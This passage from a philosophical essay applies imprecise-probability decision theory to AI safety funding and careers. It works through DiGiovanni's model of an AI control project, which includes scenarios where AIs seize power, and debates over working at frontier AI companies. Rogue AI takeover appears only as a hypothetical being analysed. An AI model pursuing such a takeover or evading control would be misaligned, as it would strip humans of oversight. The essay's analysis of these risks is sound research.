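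The researcher Carl Shulman replied that Jane's range was suspiciously convenient. If every value in a range gets equal weight, only a range centred on 0.5 makes the expected effect exactly zero. This is a good objection to treating the job as exactly neutral, but MacAskill's example doesn't depend on exact neutrality. Any range that extends to both sides of 0.5, such as 0.45 to 0.65, would also leave the job good under some functions and bad under others. Shulman also objected more generally that coarse credences throw away information. He cited Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance*, which reports large losses in accuracy when people forecast international politics using rough categories instead of exact probabilities.

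Jane's example also leaves something out. Speeding up AI or slowing it down is only one effect of the job, because she would also be doing safety research. Suppose that speeding up AI is worth −1 and slowing it down is worth +1, and let s be the value of her research on the same scale. If a is her credence that she would speed AI up, the job is worth

s + 1 − 2a

With a between 0.4 and 0.6, this runs from s − 0.2 to s + 0.2. If her research is worth 0.5, the job is worth 0.3 to 0.7, and she should take it even though she has no idea whether she would speed AI up. If her research is worth only 0.1, the range is −0.1 to +0.3, and the two options are incomparable. Uncertainty about the sign of one effect therefore makes the sign of the total uncertain only if that effect could be large enough to outweigh the others.

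MacAskill had said that there are thousands of considerations for and against any action. In Shulman's experience, people who say this rarely list them, and anyone who seriously tries to list the main ones ends up with a manageable number. If so, Jane can go through the main ways her work might do harm and ask how bad each could be.

### How safety work could backfire

AI safety work could do harm by making AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make AI systems do what people want. The method also helped companies turn language models into popular products. The harm depends on how soon somebody else would have found it. If others would have developed the method within months, the safety researchers sped up progress by months at most, and in return they gained experience in controlling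 real systems.

Donors can also end up supporting the companies that build the technology. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill suggested two things a philanthropist could do about AI risk, one of which was to fund technical and policy work at OpenAI. OpenAI has since become one of the leading developers of advanced AI. Such a grant could have made OpenAI more careful, but it could also have helped the company grow, and it is still hard to say which effect would have been larger.

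False reassurance is harder to observe. In 2019 MacAskill was fairly optimistic about AI partly because public opinion and regulation usually make societies slow and cautious with dangerous technologies. Safety research could weaken that protection if its results persuade the public that the problem is under control. It could also strengthen that protection, since a test that reveals dangerous behaviour gives regulators evidence to act on. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether researchers are free to publish bad news.

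Safety work might also intensify a race. A company that trusts its safety team may release systems sooner, and its rivals may hurry to keep up. National policy has a similar problem, as Chevalier noted when she discussed how other countries might respond to an American slowdown. But much of the policy work that Greaves and MacAskill recommend is meant to help countries and companies cooperate, so this casts more doubt on some projects than on others.

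Finally, donations may pay for safety work that companies would have done anyway. MacAskill compared AI developers to an arms manufacturer that has been warned its new bomb could kill its own designers and directors. He put the chance that it would blow itself up by mistake at well below 1%, because people try very hard not to die. If AI companies have equally strong incentives, donations add less than they seem to. This alone only makes the benefit smaller, and the donation does harm only if the company spends the money it saves on something dangerous, such as building more powerful models faster. Greaves and MacAskill say it is crucial to their argument that AI risk is neglected. When they wrote, they knew of only one major foundation that focused on it, and that foundation spent less than $30 million a year.

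AI safety work avoids a doubt that affects other efforts to prevent extinction. If the future will contain more suffering than happiness, helping humanity survive could be bad. In the AI takeover scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill describe, however, a large civilisation, perhaps made up mostly of conscious machines, lasts for a very long time whether or not the takeover happens. Safety work tries to make that civilisation better, which is worth doing even if its existence is bad overall. This argument is weaker for AI catastrophes that would leave nobody alive.

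These possibilities make it reasonable to include some probability functions on which a particular project does net harm, especially if the project strengthens a leading developer. They give less support to the claim that safety work as a whole does harm, because most of them have a plausible counterpart in which safety work helps. But a donor funds particular projects and needs a view about each of them.

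### The dispute over working at AI companies

Jane's question became a public dispute in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

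Others who take the danger seriously have stayed at frontier companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. So a high estimate of the danger doesn't settle whether someone should work inside a frontier company, and neither do surveys that ask researchers how likely a catastrophe is.

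There is a good case for staying. A company that loses its safety staff can keep building the same systems with fewer people checking them, and outsiders can't easily study its unreleased models. But safety staff can also make a company's products more useful and its promises more believable, while a resignation can warn the public. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon left. The strength of each argument depends partly on things people can find out, such as whether safety teams have actually delayed releases and whether companies replace those who leave with people who care less about safety. Such evidence could narrow Jane's range within a few years, much more than anyone can expect for the effect of bednets on the far future.

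If Jane thinks both sides are reasonable, her representor should contain some probability functions that favour taking the job and others that favour turning it down. Under maximality, she then has no preference between the two. But Bengio's advice is about where to work and isn't an argument against safety research itself. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that does safety research.

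This matters for donors, who can fund researchers outside the frontier companies. People who disagree about Jane's job could still agree that independent research lowers the risk. A donor whose representor contained only these people's views would prefer funding that research to doing nothing, but would have no view about the job. The donor would lose that preference only if the representor also included a probability function on which independent research does net harm, perhaps because companies use its published results to build more powerful systems.

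## What happens when one AI safety project is modelled with ranges?

A donor who accepts maximality prefers a safety project to doing nothing only if the project isn't harmful overall under any function in their representor. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that an impartial altruist has no good reason to exclude functions under which it is harmful. His example is AI control, which develops ways to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to.

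His model divides the long-run future into four possibilities. In three of them, a civilisation from Earth makes one set of values permanent and then starts to settle space. The values are those of AIs that have taken power from humans (the rogue future), of relatively benevolent humans, or of relatively malevolent humans. The fourth, Other, is everything else, including a war that keeps anyone from leaving Earth.

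In the model, the project changes how likely each future is but not how good it would be. Its value is therefore

net effect = the sum, over the four futures, of (shift in probability × value of that future)

The four probabilities must still add up to 1 after they shift, so the shifts sum to zero. DiGiovanni estimates three of the shifts, and these determine the shift for malevolent humans.

| Future | Shift in probability | Value |
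|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | follows from the others | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He calls these ranges "wild guesses" and says he pulled the exact numbers "out of thin air". The value of the rogue future runs from 0 to 1 by definition, which sets the scale for the rest. The shifts are very large for a single project, since a reduction of 0.02 is 2,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion to achieve. But dividing all four shifts by 2,000 would make the net effect 2,000 times smaller without changing its sign.

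### How the sign changes

Suppose the project shifts the probabilities by −0.02 for rogue AI, +0.01 for benevolent humans, +0.001 for malevolent humans and +0.009 for Other. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

Lowering the value of the benevolent future to 0.2, the bottom of its range, makes the net effect −0.0122. The net effect becomes positive only when that future is worth more than 1.42.

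The benevolent future must be worth about twice as much as the rogue future, which is worth 0.7, before the project does more good than harm. This is because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one. Almost all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing here. If the benevolent future were worth 1, it would be clearly better than the rogue future, but the project would still do harm.

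DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of cases. In the table, the shifts and values are in the order rogue, benevolent, malevolent, Other.

| Case | Shifts | Values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent future is very good | −0.02, +0.01, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent future is poor | −0.02, +0.01, +0.001, +0.009 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| Project lowers the rogue risk | −0.005, +0.01, +0.005, −0.01 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
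| Project raises the rogue risk | +0.005, +0.01, +0.005, −0.02 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Benevolent humans gain all the freed probability | −0.002, +0.002, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Benevolent humans gain a fifth of it | −0.002, +0.0004, 0, +0.0016 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The middle pair is about whether the project lowers the risk of an AI takeover. It might raise that risk if control methods make AI companies complacent. With the other numbers in that pair, the project does good only if it lowers the rogue probability by more than 0.004, because it also moves probability from Other, worth 0.5, to malevolent humans, worth −0.1.

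In the last pair, the project lowers the rogue risk by the same amount both times, but the probability it removes is divided differently among the other futures. If the project also makes a race between countries more dangerous, much of that probability could go to futures in which a war ends civilisation. The project does good if the benevolent future gets more than 37.5% of it.

DiGiovanni concludes that a project has to pass two tests. The first is outcome robustness, which means that changing the target, such as the risk of a rogue AI, in the intended direction would be good overall. The second is implementation robustness, which means that the project does change the target in that direction, without side effects that could outweigh the benefit.

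DiGiovanni rejects averaging over the cases. The plain average of the six net effects is −0.0016, but using the midpoint of every range gives +0.0019. Someone who favors best guesses could reasonably prefer the midpoints, because DiGiovanni picked the six cases to show reversals. However, the midpoints depend on equally rough guesses about the ends of the ranges. If the top of the range were 1 instead of 2 for the benevolent future and 0.5 instead of 1.5 for Other, the midpoint estimate would be −0.0006.

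### The case for wide ranges

The calculation shows that these ranges leave the sign open, but not that anyone should adopt them. For that, DiGiovanni needs his broader argument about how little people understand the consequences of their actions. In June 2026 he restated it with three premises:

1. The normative premise: an impartial altruist is justified in preferring A to B only if they expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
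2. The conceptual premise: if someone's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. The two are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise: people's understanding of the actions open to them really is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism does not justify preferring any action to any other.

In a September 2026 follow-up, DiGiovanni explained that the normative premise does not require people to know what their idealised selves would think. Someone with exactly as much reason to expect a value of +x as −x, for every x, should expect 0. The conceptual premise restates the case against best guesses. Whether the ranges should be wide enough to include harm depends mainly on the empirical premise, which DiGiovanni supports with the argument from unawareness that Dickens disputed.

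Unawareness has two parts. One is that people understand many outcomes only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over" describes a huge number of possible worlds. In one version that DiGiovanni mentions, the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips, while in another it leaves humans 1% of that universe. One probability function might give these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse the weights. If the paperclip world is worth 0 and the other world 1, the expected value of a takeover ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges of value in his model are meant to arise this way.

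Splitting the possibilities more finely helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future give 1,024 categories, each of which needs a probability and a value, and each category would still contain good and bad versions. DiGiovanni keeps his model simple because it is meant as an illustration, and he invites critics to show that a finer one would allow a comparison.

The other part of unawareness is that some outcomes haven't occurred to anyone. A model can include them only as a catch-all, "every possibility not already listed", and it is hard to say how an action changes the catch-all's probability or value. In the control model, "Other" includes this catch-all and some possibilities that people can name.

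The outcomes people have thought of are also a biased sample. Someone who wants to act may notice more reasons to act, and a fearful person may notice more ways to fail. People also get many of their ideas from friends and from what they happen to read. If most of the considerations someone has found favour a project, that may be better evidence about how they searched than about the considerations they missed.

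The pseudonymous writer titotal illustrates this with fish in an essay from EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). A man who has never heard of fish sees four green fish and one red one in a friend's tank. If the five were a random sample of ocean fish, and he had started out thinking every proportion equally likely, he could be about 89% confident that green fish outnumber red ones in the ocean (titotal says 97%). But the sample may not be random, since the friend may simply prefer green fish.

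In titotal's AI version, a wealthy donor wants to found a safety-focused AI company. A think tank describes five equally likely scenarios, four of which turn out well. titotal argues that if the donor was clueless about the company's long-run effects before seeing the scenarios, they should still be clueless afterwards.

That goes slightly too far. Unless the tank's contents have nothing to do with the ocean's, four green fish out of five are some evidence for green. But weak evidence may not be enough to decide a question. The funder's range for S, for example, still extended below one half after a weakly favourable pilot study. This is closer to DiGiovanni's position, which allows that the think tank's report could be evidence without being decisive.

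titotal also describes what would help. If only 20 other fish existed, each as likely to be red as green, the man could be about 75% confident that green was ahead overall. He would also have a reason to guess green if he learned that red scales take more energy to grow. The second case is the more useful one for AI safety, because it does not require listing most of the possible futures. A donor might argue that people who try to prevent something usually make it less likely, whatever else they fail to foresee. DiGiovanni thinks this rule of thumb becomes unreliable when the thing to prevent depends on unfamiliar technology and on how rival companies and governments react. That is a good reason to doubt the rule, though it doesn't make the rule worthless.

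### Do unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill and Soares have suggested that the effects nobody has thought of should cancel out in expectation, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. The catch-all would then make no difference to the choice, and a donor could rely on the effects they know about.

DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect upsets the balance. For example, someone campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might realise that public sympathy for AIs could help a hostile AI take over. Should this make them more pessimistic about the effects they haven't thought of?

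What a campaigner should expect from undiscovered considerations depends on how they think discovery works. Suppose there are ten unknown considerations, each worth +1 or −1, and the first one found is worth −1. If exactly five were good and five bad, the remaining nine add up to +1. If the campaigner instead treated every proportion of good to bad as equally likely, the discovery makes bad ones more likely, and the remaining nine have an expected total of −3. Before the discovery, both assumptions gave an expected total of zero. A campaigner who can't choose between the two assumptions can't assume that the remaining considerations cancel out.

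One reader of DiGiovanni's summary replied that this is good news, because a discovery that shows which way earlier estimates were biased lets people correct them. This is right when the direction of the correction is clear, but in the example it could be upwards or downwards. People also rarely know how many considerations they have missed or why they missed them.

Even if the cancelling-out reply is right, it doesn't establish that the control project does good. In the pair of cases with net effects of +0.0058 and −0.0122, the catch-all, Other, is worth 0 and so contributes nothing. The sign still flips because the value of the benevolent future is uncertain.

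The reply does help with side effects. If the project did not change the probabilities of Other and the malevolent future, any probability it removed from the rogue future would go to the benevolent one. The project would then do good whenever it lowered the rogue risk and the benevolent future was better than the rogue one.

### If coarse models work in everyday life

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects, as Dickens did with the sandwich, that everyday choices involve the same gaps in understanding as choices about the far future. DiGiovanni again answers that in everyday life people know the mechanisms and have a long record of success. Neither is true of the long-run effects of AI control. Nobody has seen a company manage systems much more capable than its staff, or seen which values survive when a civilisation settles space.

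DiGiovanni also thinks that the record of attempts to improve the long-run future is discouraging. Early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Campaigns that describe how intelligent farmed animals are may lead people to eat smaller animals in larger numbers. In an example he borrows from Greaves and MacAskill, someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have spread Christianity by force instead of supporting science. If people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse a verdict, they will probably discover more.

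But this list of reversals is also a biased sample, because people remember the plans that backfired and have less reason to write about those that went roughly as expected. By DiGiovanni's own argument, the list can't show how often reversals happen. Still, careful people have sometimes been wrong about whether their work was helping, which is enough to justify some caution about AI control.

A commenter on the 2025 post argued that if people have tried hard to find plausible ways for a project to backfire and found none, this is evidence that few exist. This is fair for projects with no known problems, but researchers have already identified several plausible ways for AI safety work to do harm. For AI control, a search is therefore more useful for estimating the size of the known harms than for reassurance that none exist.

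#### West's limit on changes of mind

Ben West takes a more mathematical approach in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), where he argues that people often have the relevant facts but haven't worked out what follows from them. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef will eat more chicken, and that a chicken provides fewer calories than a cow, without noticing that a campaign against beef could increase the number of animals on factory farms. On this view, unawareness is mostly unfinished thinking, and people can estimate how much is left.

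Let v be someone's current estimate of how much better A is than B. Assume they can't predict whether more thinking will raise or lower it, since otherwise they should change it now. Let R be the variance of the final estimate, the one they would reach by thinking without limit. The chance that A would then no longer come out ahead is at most

1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R)

If v is 10 and the standard deviation (the square root of R) is 5, the chance is at most 20%. If the standard deviation is 20, the limit is 80%, which is little help.

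West proposes estimating R from how much the estimate has moved so far, assuming that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. Stockfish, a leading chess program, uses a similar idea. In West's example, Stockfish's preferred move changes at the 16th round of search and changes back at the 18th, so it searches for longer. It stops at the 20th round, when the move has stayed the same for three rounds.

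In the comments, Pedro Afonso pointed out that chess programs judge positions well because developers have trained them on huge numbers of similar games, but no such training is available for the far future. West replied that the formula holds for any distribution but agreed that estimates of R deserve some scepticism. The essay also acknowledges that R may be large and that the available information may be poor.

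The formula is useful to someone with a precise credence who wants to know when to stop thinking. It is less useful to someone with a representor, because each function in the representor has its own v and R. A project might be worth +30 under one function and −10 under another, with little chance that more thinking would reverse either. The formula would then show that the disagreement is stable, but it wouldn't show which function to use.

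West suspects that the most convincing historical reversals happened because people lacked facts, rather than because they failed to reason about the facts they had. If so, the historical record is weaker evidence that people overlook what their own knowledge implies. But a donor who wants to do good has to worry about missing facts as well as failures of reasoning. For instance, the value of a future run by AIs depends on facts about those AIs that nobody can work out yet.

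### From a clear case to a real one

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, tests the empirical premise by starting from a choice that almost everyone finds clear. In the paper's story, passengers travel towards a country whose people hold views about the impartial good that are no better justified than the opposite views. Each station represents a decision that is slightly less clear than the one before. The passengers want to get off as late as possible before the border, but they aren't told where it is.

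At the first station, the choice is whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. At the next, someone can stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to wipe out humanity. Later stations replace the AI with bioengineers and then with the leaders of nuclear states. Further on, the choice is whether to persuade the American government to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last station listed is building up the AI safety community in general.

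The choices become less clear partly because a catastrophe that falls short of extinction might make humanity safer. Buhler calls this the Smokey Bear effect, after the mascot of an American campaign against forest fires. Putting out every small fire can make later fires worse. Similarly, people who survived a nuclear war might take much more care to avoid another.

A short calculation shows how this can undermine a clear verdict. Suppose an attempt to destroy humanity would succeed with probability a. If nobody makes the attempt, the later risk of extinction is 20%. If humanity survives an attempt, the later risk is lower by c. Preventing the attempt improves humanity's chance of survival only if

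c < 0.8a ÷ (1 − a)

For an AI with a 90% chance of success, this always holds, because c can't be more than 0.2. For an attack with a 10% chance, it holds as long as c is below 0.089. For one with a 1% chance, c has to be below 0.008. (This counts only survival. The people an attack would kill are a further reason to prevent it.)

If someone's representor includes every value of c from 0 to 0.05, preventing the attempt is better under every function as long as a is above about 6%. If the highest value of c is 0.06, the threshold rises to about 7%. The clear verdict ends where the range reaches the break-even point, not where understanding suddenly collapses. Two reasonable people can therefore place the border differently, which is why the passengers can't find it.

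One commenter objected that the choice about the extinction button is clear only because the button's description includes the consequences. If the button were merely labelled as catastrophic, nobody could be sure what it did. Buhler answered with the case of the hostile AI, where the choice still seems clear even though the AI might fail and the outcome is therefore uncertain. The commenter replied that this example works only to the extent that we already have some idea of the long-run value of stopping the AI.

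Buhler distinguishes two versions of the empirical premise. The button is a counterexample to the version that covers every conceivable decision, but not to the one that covers only decisions people actually face, and Buhler does not try to name a real action that would refute the narrower version. DiGiovanni intended that narrower version and accepts that much better evidence could make some comparisons possible. But the story gives him good reason to explain why comparisons should be impossible in every real decision when they are possible in some imaginary ones with uncertain outcomes.

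AI control is a good test because it is meant to help with the decision at the second station, where someone can stop an AI that is trying to take over. The research itself belongs further along the line, because a researcher today has to guess whether companies will adopt the methods, whether the methods will work on more capable systems, and whether companies will take bigger risks because they have them. Each guess widens the range, but people can study all three. The story also assumes that extinction is bad, whereas a donor using DiGiovanni's model also has to compare a rogue AI's civilisation with a human one.

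### Which ranges would have to narrow

Knowing only the exact shifts in probability, or only the exact value of each future, would not show whether the project's net effect is positive or negative. If the shifts were certain to be −0.02, +0.01, +0.001 and +0.009, the ranges for the values would still allow a net effect anywhere from −0.0203 to +0.0336. If instead each future were worth the midpoint of its range, and the project did not change the chance of the malevolent future, the net effect would run from about −0.0038 to +0.0075.

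Suppose, then, that the project lowers the probability of the rogue future by d and doesn't lower the probability of any other future. A share s of this goes to the benevolent future, and the rest goes to futures whose average value is X. The net effect is

d × [s × value of benevolent future + (1 − s) × X − value of rogue future]

The size of d doesn't affect the sign, so a donor needs to know only that the project lowers the rogue risk, not whether it does so by 0.02 or by 0.00002. The ranges for the malevolent future and Other can also stay as wide as DiGiovanni makes them, provided the ranges for the other three quantities are narrow enough. The table gives one combination that would make the project better than doing nothing under every function.

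| Quantity | In DiGiovanni's model | Narrow enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the rogue future | −0.02 to +0.01 | Always below 0 |
| Value of the rogue future | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Value of the benevolent future | 0.2 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Share of the freed probability that goes to the benevolent future | From 20% to 100% in the last pair of cases | At least 54% |

In the worst case these ranges allow, the rogue future is worth 0.3, the benevolent future is worth 1, and the remaining 46% all goes to a malevolent future worth −0.5. The expression in brackets is then 0.54 − 0.23 − 0.3 = 0.01, which is just positive.

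The shift in the rogue future is the easiest of these to study. Researchers can test whether control methods catch AI systems that misbehave, and outsiders can watch whether companies with better methods release riskier systems. This evidence could make an increase in the probability of a takeover hard to believe, though it would not reveal the exact change.

Where the freed probability goes is harder to establish, because it depends on who controls the AI systems that don't go rogue and on whether countries can avoid a war over them. Control methods work for anyone who uses them, including a dictator, so a donor might be more confident about a package that combines control research with efforts to prevent any small group from seizing power. Such a package could raise the share of the freed probability that goes to the benevolent future.

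The values assigned to the rogue and benevolent futures are the hardest to test. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might reflect less than AIs before making their values permanent, or cooperate less. These are reasons to doubt that a human future would be excellent, but they give much weaker support to a function that assigns 0.2 to a future created by relatively benevolent people and 0.7 to one created by AIs that seized power. Benevolent people would at least be trying to make things go well for others, whereas nobody would have chosen the rogue AIs' goals for that purpose.

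The model allows this combination partly because DiGiovanni makes the simplifying assumption that the uncertainties about the two futures are independent, so any value of the rogue future can be paired with any value of the benevolent one. But some of the uncertainty affects both futures. For example, both could be better than expected if an advanced civilisation can easily create large numbers of happy beings. Under one function, the benevolent future might then be worth 0.9 and the rogue one 0.8, while under another they might be worth 0.4 and 0.1. The two futures' ranges overlap, but the benevolent future is better under both functions.

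If that were true of every function in the representor, and all the probability taken from the rogue future went to the benevolent one, the project would be better than doing nothing as long as it lowered the rogue risk. If some of that probability went to worse futures, the benevolent future would have to be better by a wider margin. DiGiovanni could reply that some of his doubts, such as whether humans are unusually stubborn about philosophy, apply to only one of the two futures. But for these doubts alone to leave it unclear whether the project is better than doing nothing, he would need to show that they are strong enough to cancel the advantage of having people in charge who are trying to do good.

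## Should a few dissenting probabilities block a verdict?

Suppose a donor finds that an AI control project does more good than harm under every probability function in their representor except one. Maximality requires all the functions to agree, so the donor has no preference between the project and doing nothing. This holds even if, in expectation, the project saves billions of lives under the other functions and causes one death under the exception.

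Magnus Vinding presses this objection in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an entry in the EA Forum's 2026 competition. In his starkest example, a group of sentient beings will be tortured for life. Doing nothing will certainly prevent none of the torture. Acting has an expected effect somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. Because that range includes a tiny loss, maximality permits doing nothing.

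Some of the other rules do no better. E-admissibility also permits doing nothing, since that is the best option under the function with the extra nanosecond. Γ-maximin requires doing nothing, because that has the better worst case. Minimax regret selects acting, because the maximum regret from acting is a nanosecond of torture.

Vinding accepts that unanimity may be enough for a preference, but objects to the further claim that, without it, an impartial altruist has no reason to favour either option. A rule about what is permitted doesn't imply this, since people can have more reason to choose one permitted option than another. One commenter replied that we already have ordinary moral reasons to prevent torture, whatever we think about total consequences. Vinding agreed that such reasons exist, but his example is about consequences alone, and it is hard to believe that those consequences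 favour neither option.

He also objects to how maximality responds to evidence. In the earlier example, S has a probability p of 0.45 to 0.65 of lowering the risk from AI, and its expected value is 200p − 100. Suppose a pilot produces a result that is 1.2 times as likely if S works as if it backfires. The funder then has no preference between S and doing nothing. If the result is instead 1.25 times as likely, the funder strictly prefers S. Maximizing expected value with a precise credence also has a threshold, but someone close to it thinks the two options are almost equally good. The funder at the threshold for S thinks its expected value could be anything from 0 to almost 40.

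### Do only the ends of the range matter?

The post *a note against the maximality rule* makes a related objection, using the example of a pause in AI development. A campaigner whose probability that a pause reduces existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65 can support a pause, oppose it or do neither. Supporting it is best at 0.65 and opposing it is best at 0.45, so maximality permits all three. The note argues that the verdict would be the same if the campaigner had only those two probabilities. Most of the range is above one half, so it would take less evidence to turn the campaigner in favour of a pause than against it, but this doesn't affect the verdict. The note adds that all three options would also be permitted for someone with exactly even odds.

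Under maximality, only the ends of the range matter here. If supporting a pause is worth 200p − 100, its advantage over doing nothing grows steadily with p, so if it is better at both ends, it is better everywhere in between. Under E-admissibility, the middle can matter too. Suppose the campaigner also has an option with a sure benefit of 5, and opposing a pause is worth 100 − 200p. The sure benefit is best when p is between 0.475 and 0.525, so E-admissibility permits it if the representor contains every value from 0.45 to 0.65, but not if it contains only those two values.

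The comparison with even odds goes too far. A campaigner who could support a pause, oppose it or do neither, and who had a precise credence of 0.5, would support it if doing so came with any bonus. With the range, the bonus would have to exceed 20, because at 0.45 supporting a pause is worth −10 before the bonus and opposing it +10.

The note also likens maximality to motivated reasoning, because a person can defend indecision by finding one plausible scenario in which each option fails, without asking how likely those scenarios are. This comparison is unfair to the rule itself, since every function already weighs the scenarios by their probabilities. It works better as a warning about how people build representors, because someone who would rather not reach a verdict can usually think of one more function to include.

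The note suggests that defenders could present maximality as a principle of caution, under which people choose an action only if its most pessimistic plausible case beats the most optimistic case for every alternative. That rule is much stricter than maximality. S-plus, which is S with a guaranteed extra benefit of 1, is better than S under every probability function, but it would fail this test because their ranges overlap.

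### Vinding's graded index

Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. If A is better than B under every function, A is fully favoured, with a score of 1. If neither is better under every function, the score is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range)

A positive score favours A and a negative one favours B. The range for S is −10 to +30, with a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20. Doing nothing is worth 0, so S scores 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, against it. This equals the share of S's range above zero (three quarters) minus the share below (one quarter). Against K, which has a sure benefit of 5, S scores (10 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.25. In the torture case, acting scores almost 1.

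The index rises gradually as the pilot study of S becomes more favourable:

| How many times as likely the result is if S works | Expected value of S | Maximality | Vinding's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | −10 to +30 | No preference | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | −5 to +34 | No preference | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | −1 to +38 | No preference | 0.95 |
| 1.25 | +1 to +40 | Prefers S | 1 |

Small, certain benefits also still affect the score. Suppose a donation of bednets saves one life directly, while its long-run effects could be anything from 100 lives lost to 100 saved. The total effect ranges from −99 to +101 lives, and the donation's score relative to doing nothing is 0.01. If the long-run effects could be ten times as large, the score falls to 0.001. Maximality gives no preference in either case.

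Vinding thinks the score could guide how much to stake on an option and how urgently to look for more information. Mogensen, one of the competition's judges, was unsure what a graded preference is, because it seems that a person either prefers A to B or doesn't. A donor with a large budget could give more to projects with higher scores, but somebody deciding whether to take a job has to accept or decline it.

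Elga objected that midpoints bring back the precision that ranges were meant to avoid. Vinding replies that any other point would build in optimism or pessimism, and that the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error. He adds that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and that treating the torture case as undecided is more arbitrary than using a midpoint. He offers the midpoint formula as an example, and his broader argument for graded comparisons doesn't depend on it.

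### Adding the same background to both options

Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, pointed out that the index violates independence, the principle that adding the same consequences to two options should not change which is better. Vinding worked through an example with four functions:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
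| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A scores 0.5 against B without the background and −0.5 with it. Adding the background doesn't change the difference between A and B under any function, but it changes which functions set the ends of the ranges. Γ-maximin and the Hurwicz rule also reverse their verdicts, because they use the same ends. Maximality yields no preference between A and B in either case.

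Vinding answers that such reversals can happen only where maximality gives no verdict, so a person who follows the index never contradicts a unanimous verdict. He agrees that it would be absurd if adding the same things to two known outcomes changed which was better. But he thinks someone choosing before the outcomes are known is comparing expectations about total outcomes, which the background can affect differently for the two options.

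This answer is hard to accept for an impartial altruist, whose total includes everything of value in the universe. Suppose a funder's representor has three functions, which disagree about S and also about the rest of the world, which S cannot affect:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | −10 | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| Rest of the world | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
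| Rest of the world with S | 990 | −1,010 | 30 | −10 |

The funder favours S when looking at it alone, but favours doing nothing when looking at the total, because S happens to be harmful under both of the probability functions that are most extreme about everything else. To rank a safety project by the total, a donor would first need a view about distant events that the project doesn't affect.

The donor could avoid this by calculating the difference between two options under each function and taking the midpoint of those differences, as Clifton suggested. The background then cancels out. In Vinding's example, the differences between A and B run from −1 to +1 both times, so the midpoint is 0 and A and B tie.

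The drawback is that the resulting preferences can be circular. Suppose project X is worth 1, 1 and −4 under three probability functions, and project Y is worth −2, 3 and −2. X minus Y ranges from −2 to +3, so X ranks above Y. Y is also worth between −2 and +3 compared with doing nothing, so Y ranks above doing nothing. But X is worth between −4 and +1, so doing nothing ranks above X. Clifton wasn't sure that graded preferences must avoid this circularity. A donor with enough money for only one project would still need some other way to choose.

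### Does it matter how many functions agree?

Much of the veto objection's appeal comes from the idea that a single dissenting function should lose to the majority. A commenter on Vinding's essay replied that the functions in a representor shouldn't be counted as votes. A person uses a set of functions because their information isn't enough to pick one, and each function is one acceptable way of filling in what is missing. Nothing about the set makes one member more typical or authoritative than another.

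Counting is difficult in any case, because a range contains infinitely many functions. As with the cube factory, the share that favours S over doing nothing depends on how the funder describes the functions. If equal stretches of p count equally, the share is 75%. If equal stretches of the odds that S works, p ÷ (1 − p), count equally, it is about 82%. With the odds that S backfires, it is about 67%. Choosing a description therefore amounts to supplying the weights that the funder lacks.

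Vinding's index depends only on the ends of the range, not on how many functions support each value, so it doesn't fully answer his own complaint about outliers. If S is worth −10 under nearly every function in a representor and +30 under just one, the index is 0.5, the same as if the proportions were reversed. Vinding recognises this and suggests adding structure to the set to show which functions have better support.

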